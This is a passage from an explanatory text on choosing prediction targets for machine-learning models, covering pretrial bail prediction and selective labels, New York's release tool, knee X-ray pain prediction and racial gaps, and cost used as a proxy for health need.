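Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a judge would jail each defendant, without any data on what defendants did afterwards. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used each model to choose which of them to jail. The table compares the two models with the second most lenient fifth of judges.

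| Who picks the extra people to jail | Fall in missed court dates if 6.6 points more are jailed | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The actual judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of judges' choices | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of judges' choices outperformed the judges it imitated, much as the chess models outperformed the players they imitated. When a judge departed from the usual pattern, something outside the data, such as the defendant's manner in court, must have influenced the decision. On average, these departures made the judges' predictions worse. Models trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the judges, so averaging across judges does not fully explain the improvement.

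Imitating the judges produced between a third and a half of the improvement in the table, because it removed much of their inconsistency. It could not remove mistakes that followed a regular pattern, which matter most for rationalized misconduct.

A judge might also release a risky defendant out of concern for the defendant's children, not because of a mistake about risk. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used the same bail data to test whether any goals and private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. They concluded that none could for at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, who responded too little to differences in risk.

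This conclusion also needs an assumption about goals, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Rambachan and Ludwig assumed that only certain recorded facts could affect how much a judge minded jailing someone, and they tried several lists of these facts, such as race and age together. Ludwig also worked on the original bail study, so their study is not an independent replication.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

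A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker determines which cases have an outcome to learn from. If *Y* = 1 means missing court, *X* is the information in the file and *D* = 1 means release, a developer wants the first of these probabilities but trains the model on the second:

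P(Y = 1 | X) and P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model's predictions apply only to people whom a human has already selected.

Suppose two judges each see 200 defendants whose files look identical. In each group, 100 have a relative in the courtroom, a fact missing from the files. Ten of these 100 would miss court if released, compared with 50 of the other 100. The strict judge releases only those with a relative present. The lenient judge also releases half of the others.

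| Judge | Released | Missed court | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Lenient | 150 | 35 | 50 |

A model trained on the strict judge's cases predicts that people with this file miss court 10% of the time. If the court released all 200 people, the developer would expect 20 to miss court, but 60 would.

The same problem limited the weapon model for New York's stops. It also arises in medical treatment, because a hospital can't observe how an untreated patient would have responded to a drug.

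### Lenient judges, bounds and random checks

The lenient judge's decisions supply some of the missing outcomes. This judge released 50 more people than the strict judge, and 25 more missed court, so the extra people had a 50% risk. If the remaining 50 people have the same risk, releasing everyone would lead to 35 + 25 = 60 missed court dates, which is the correct total. But the remaining 50 might be riskier, and then this straight-line estimate would be too low.

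The comparison assumes that courts assign cases to judges at random and that judges affect attendance only by releasing or jailing people. If the lenient judge also explained court dates more clearly, some of the difference in attendance would come from the explanation. Police officers choose many of the people they stop, so comparing lenient and strict officers would be harder to justify.

We can bound the rate without guessing how many of the remaining 50 would miss court. If none would, the total is 35, and if all would, it is 85, so the true rate is between 17.5% and 42.5%. The strict judge's cases alone would give a range of 5% to 55%. We can use the narrower range for the strict judge's defendants only because we can assume they resemble the lenient judge's.

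Kleinberg and colleagues used both ideas. For their main estimate, they assumed that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar files, the assumption that fails in the invented example. They then assumed the worst case, that everyone whom even the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the estimated fall in missed court dates shrank from 24.7% to about 14%, and the possible reduction in jailing from 42% to about 19%.

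They also checked whether judges were using valuable information missing from the file. In the invented example, a model trained on the lenient judge's releases would predict that 23% of people with this file miss court, but only 10% of the people the strict judge released did. In the New York data, predictions from the most lenient judges' cases closely matched outcomes for the people stricter judges released. This suggests that hidden information was not a large problem, although the check can't cover people whom every judge would have jailed.

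A randomized check could narrow the range. Suppose the court used a lottery to release 20 of the 50 people whom the lenient judge would have jailed, and ten of the 20 missed court. The 95% interval for the risk among all 50 would run from about 30% to 70%, which would narrow the range for all 200 to about 25–35%. The check requires no assumption about hidden information, but someone has to accept the risk of those releases. Police could not lawfully use a lottery to decide whom to search.

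Another remedy uses agreement between professionals to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method that assumes a bad outcome when many decision-makers would consistently reject a case. In the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), combining such agreement with observed outcomes worked best in every scenario except one that the researchers identify as the method's failure mode. Like majority copying, the method fails when officers share a bad habit. Comparing judges would not help then either, because there would be no lenient judge to supply the missing outcomes.

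Selective labels can also make a model unfair, though the direction is hard to guess. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021) estimated that two models trained on New York bail outcomes discriminated against Black defendants, even though race was not an input. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the near-random assignment of New York's judges to correct for the missing outcomes. They report that the resulting models removed this discrimination and also predicted more accurately. Selective labels could instead favour Black defendants if judges release them only when they seem unusually safe in court, because a model could then underestimate their risk.

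### New York's release tool

New York courts now receive advice based on a tool that predicts court attendance. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020) describes how two research groups, one led by Ludwig, developed the tool from about a million cases. They set aside 363,882 of these to estimate what people who had not been released would have done if released. The city introduced the tool in late 2019, and the *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (New York City Criminal Justice Agency, 2026) still describes it as in use, with a score based on eight factors.

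In estimating the model's gains, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that judges would always follow it, but New York City's judges often don't follow the city's pretrial release assessment. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of them. When it did, judges agreed in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

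The tool recommended release for similar shares of Black, Hispanic and white people. But in violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges released 26% of Black people and 43% of white people without conditions. Adjusting for factors such as criminal history and housing reduced this gap from 17 percentage points to 9. Goh and colleagues argue that judges give these factors too much weight, since the tool already accounts for them.

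Some of the disagreement may have a legal basis, because under state law judges must also consider factors that the tool omits. Goh and colleagues could not determine whether judges had looked at the recommendations. Judges can respond to such advice. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, researchers randomly chose eight of 16 judges to receive guidelines based on predicted risk, and those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did.

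A recent validation found that, among people whom the New York tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. This figure also has the selective labels problem, since judges may have jailed the people least likely to return.

Tools of this kind don't always favour release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that when a Wisconsin risk score and judges disagreed, the score's recommendations tended to be harsher.

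### Patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Medical models often learn to reproduce a doctor's judgment. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that this limits the models to doctors' current accuracy, and cites Pierson and colleagues' 2021 study of knee X-rays as a better approach.

Radiologists usually rate knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago from white British patients. Black patients in the United States report worse knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. This may be because stress or other factors outside the knee make the pain worse, or because the grade misses physical damage that causes pain.

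Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain directly from their X-rays. They used 25,049 X-rays for training and 11,320 from other patients for testing. The data came from a research project that X-rayed its participants and asked them about pain, so who had a pain label did not depend on doctors' treatment decisions.

Black patients' pain scores were worse by an average of 10.6 points. Among people with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. Among people with the same predicted pain, it was 6.1. The share of the gap that a measure explains is:

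share explained = 1 − (gap after adjusting for the measure) / (gap before)

| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologist's grade | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Less and more education | 8% | 30% |

The model therefore explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologist's grade did (95% interval 3.2 to 11.8). *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by describing the disparities as eliminated, since more than half of the gap remained. A model trained without any Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade, while models trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much.

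The main doubt is which features of the X-rays the model used. Researchers trained other models on X-rays from the same project to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. According to Medical Independent (2025), the beer model could tell a person who avoided beer from one who did not 73% of the time. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that such models can rely on differences in X-ray equipment or clinic markings, and that blocking one shortcut often led a model to use another.

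Pierson and colleagues checked for some shortcuts. Their model still predicted pain among patients of the same race, and they found no sign that it depended on a particular clinic. But they could not identify which features of the knee it used, so tests at other hospitals would be more convincing.

Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, predicted pain for 17,157 patients from another collection. On a scale from 0 to 10, their models were off by an average of about 2 points, with similar errors across racial groups. However, pain scores differed little between the groups, and the researchers did not test how much of any racial gap the predictions explained. The result supports the general method more than the original finding about race.

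Commercial software still predicts the radiologist's grade. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes a product that outputs the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Researchers tested the product against the majority opinion of three radiologists. Several US insurers require a grade of 3 or 4 before they pay for a knee replacement. In a simulation by Pierson and colleagues, replacing the grade with predicted pain raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Whether those patients would benefit from surgery is unknown.

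### Cost as a stand-in for need

An outcome recorded for everyone can still be the wrong one to predict. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health problems. It predicted future healthcare costs, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

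Suppose two patients each need care worth $10,000. One receives all of it and the other only 60%. A model that predicts their costs perfectly gives the second patient a score of $6,000, as if that patient were less ill. In general:

cost = need × share of the need that receives treatment

As with Maryland's death rulings, more of the same data can't separate the two factors, so the developer needs another measure of illness.

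*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that replacing cost as the prediction target would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* says that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version, but notes that they studied a single algorithm at one medical centre. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses their finding to define "label bias" and has developers check whether their prediction target is a suitable substitute for patients' needs.

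### Arrests, bail money and unlawful searches

Some outcomes depend partly on the institution whose conduct is in question. Bail models are commonly trained to predict new arrests, but an arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If 20% of released people in each of two districts commit an offence, and police arrest half of these offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model trained on these arrests would rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous. Missed court dates are a better target in this respect, because the court records them and police patrols have little effect on them.

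The decision can also change the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant who has paid bail has a financial reason to return to court. A model trained on such people might underestimate how many would miss court if the judge released them without bail. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at people whom judges had released without bail. Among the riskiest 1% of these people, 59% missed a court date, so judges were not simply misjudging how much bail people could afford.

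Outcome labels suit bail unusually well because New York law focuses the decision on one prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating sentencing the same way, since judges also weigh factors such as remorse and deterrence when they sentence. Even a perfect prediction of new crimes would therefore not be enough to determine a just sentence.

Learning from outcomes has a similar limit in police searches. Suppose officers lawfully search 100 people and find 5 weapons, then search 100 people without grounds as they leave a particular building and find 10. Even if every result is recorded accurately, a model trained on these records would rate the unlawful searches as twice as likely to turn up a weapon. A developer could have outside reviewers identify the lawful searches, then train the model to predict weapons only among those. The model could then help rank searches that officers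 were already allowed to make under the legal standard, but it would not be used to determine which searches were lawful.
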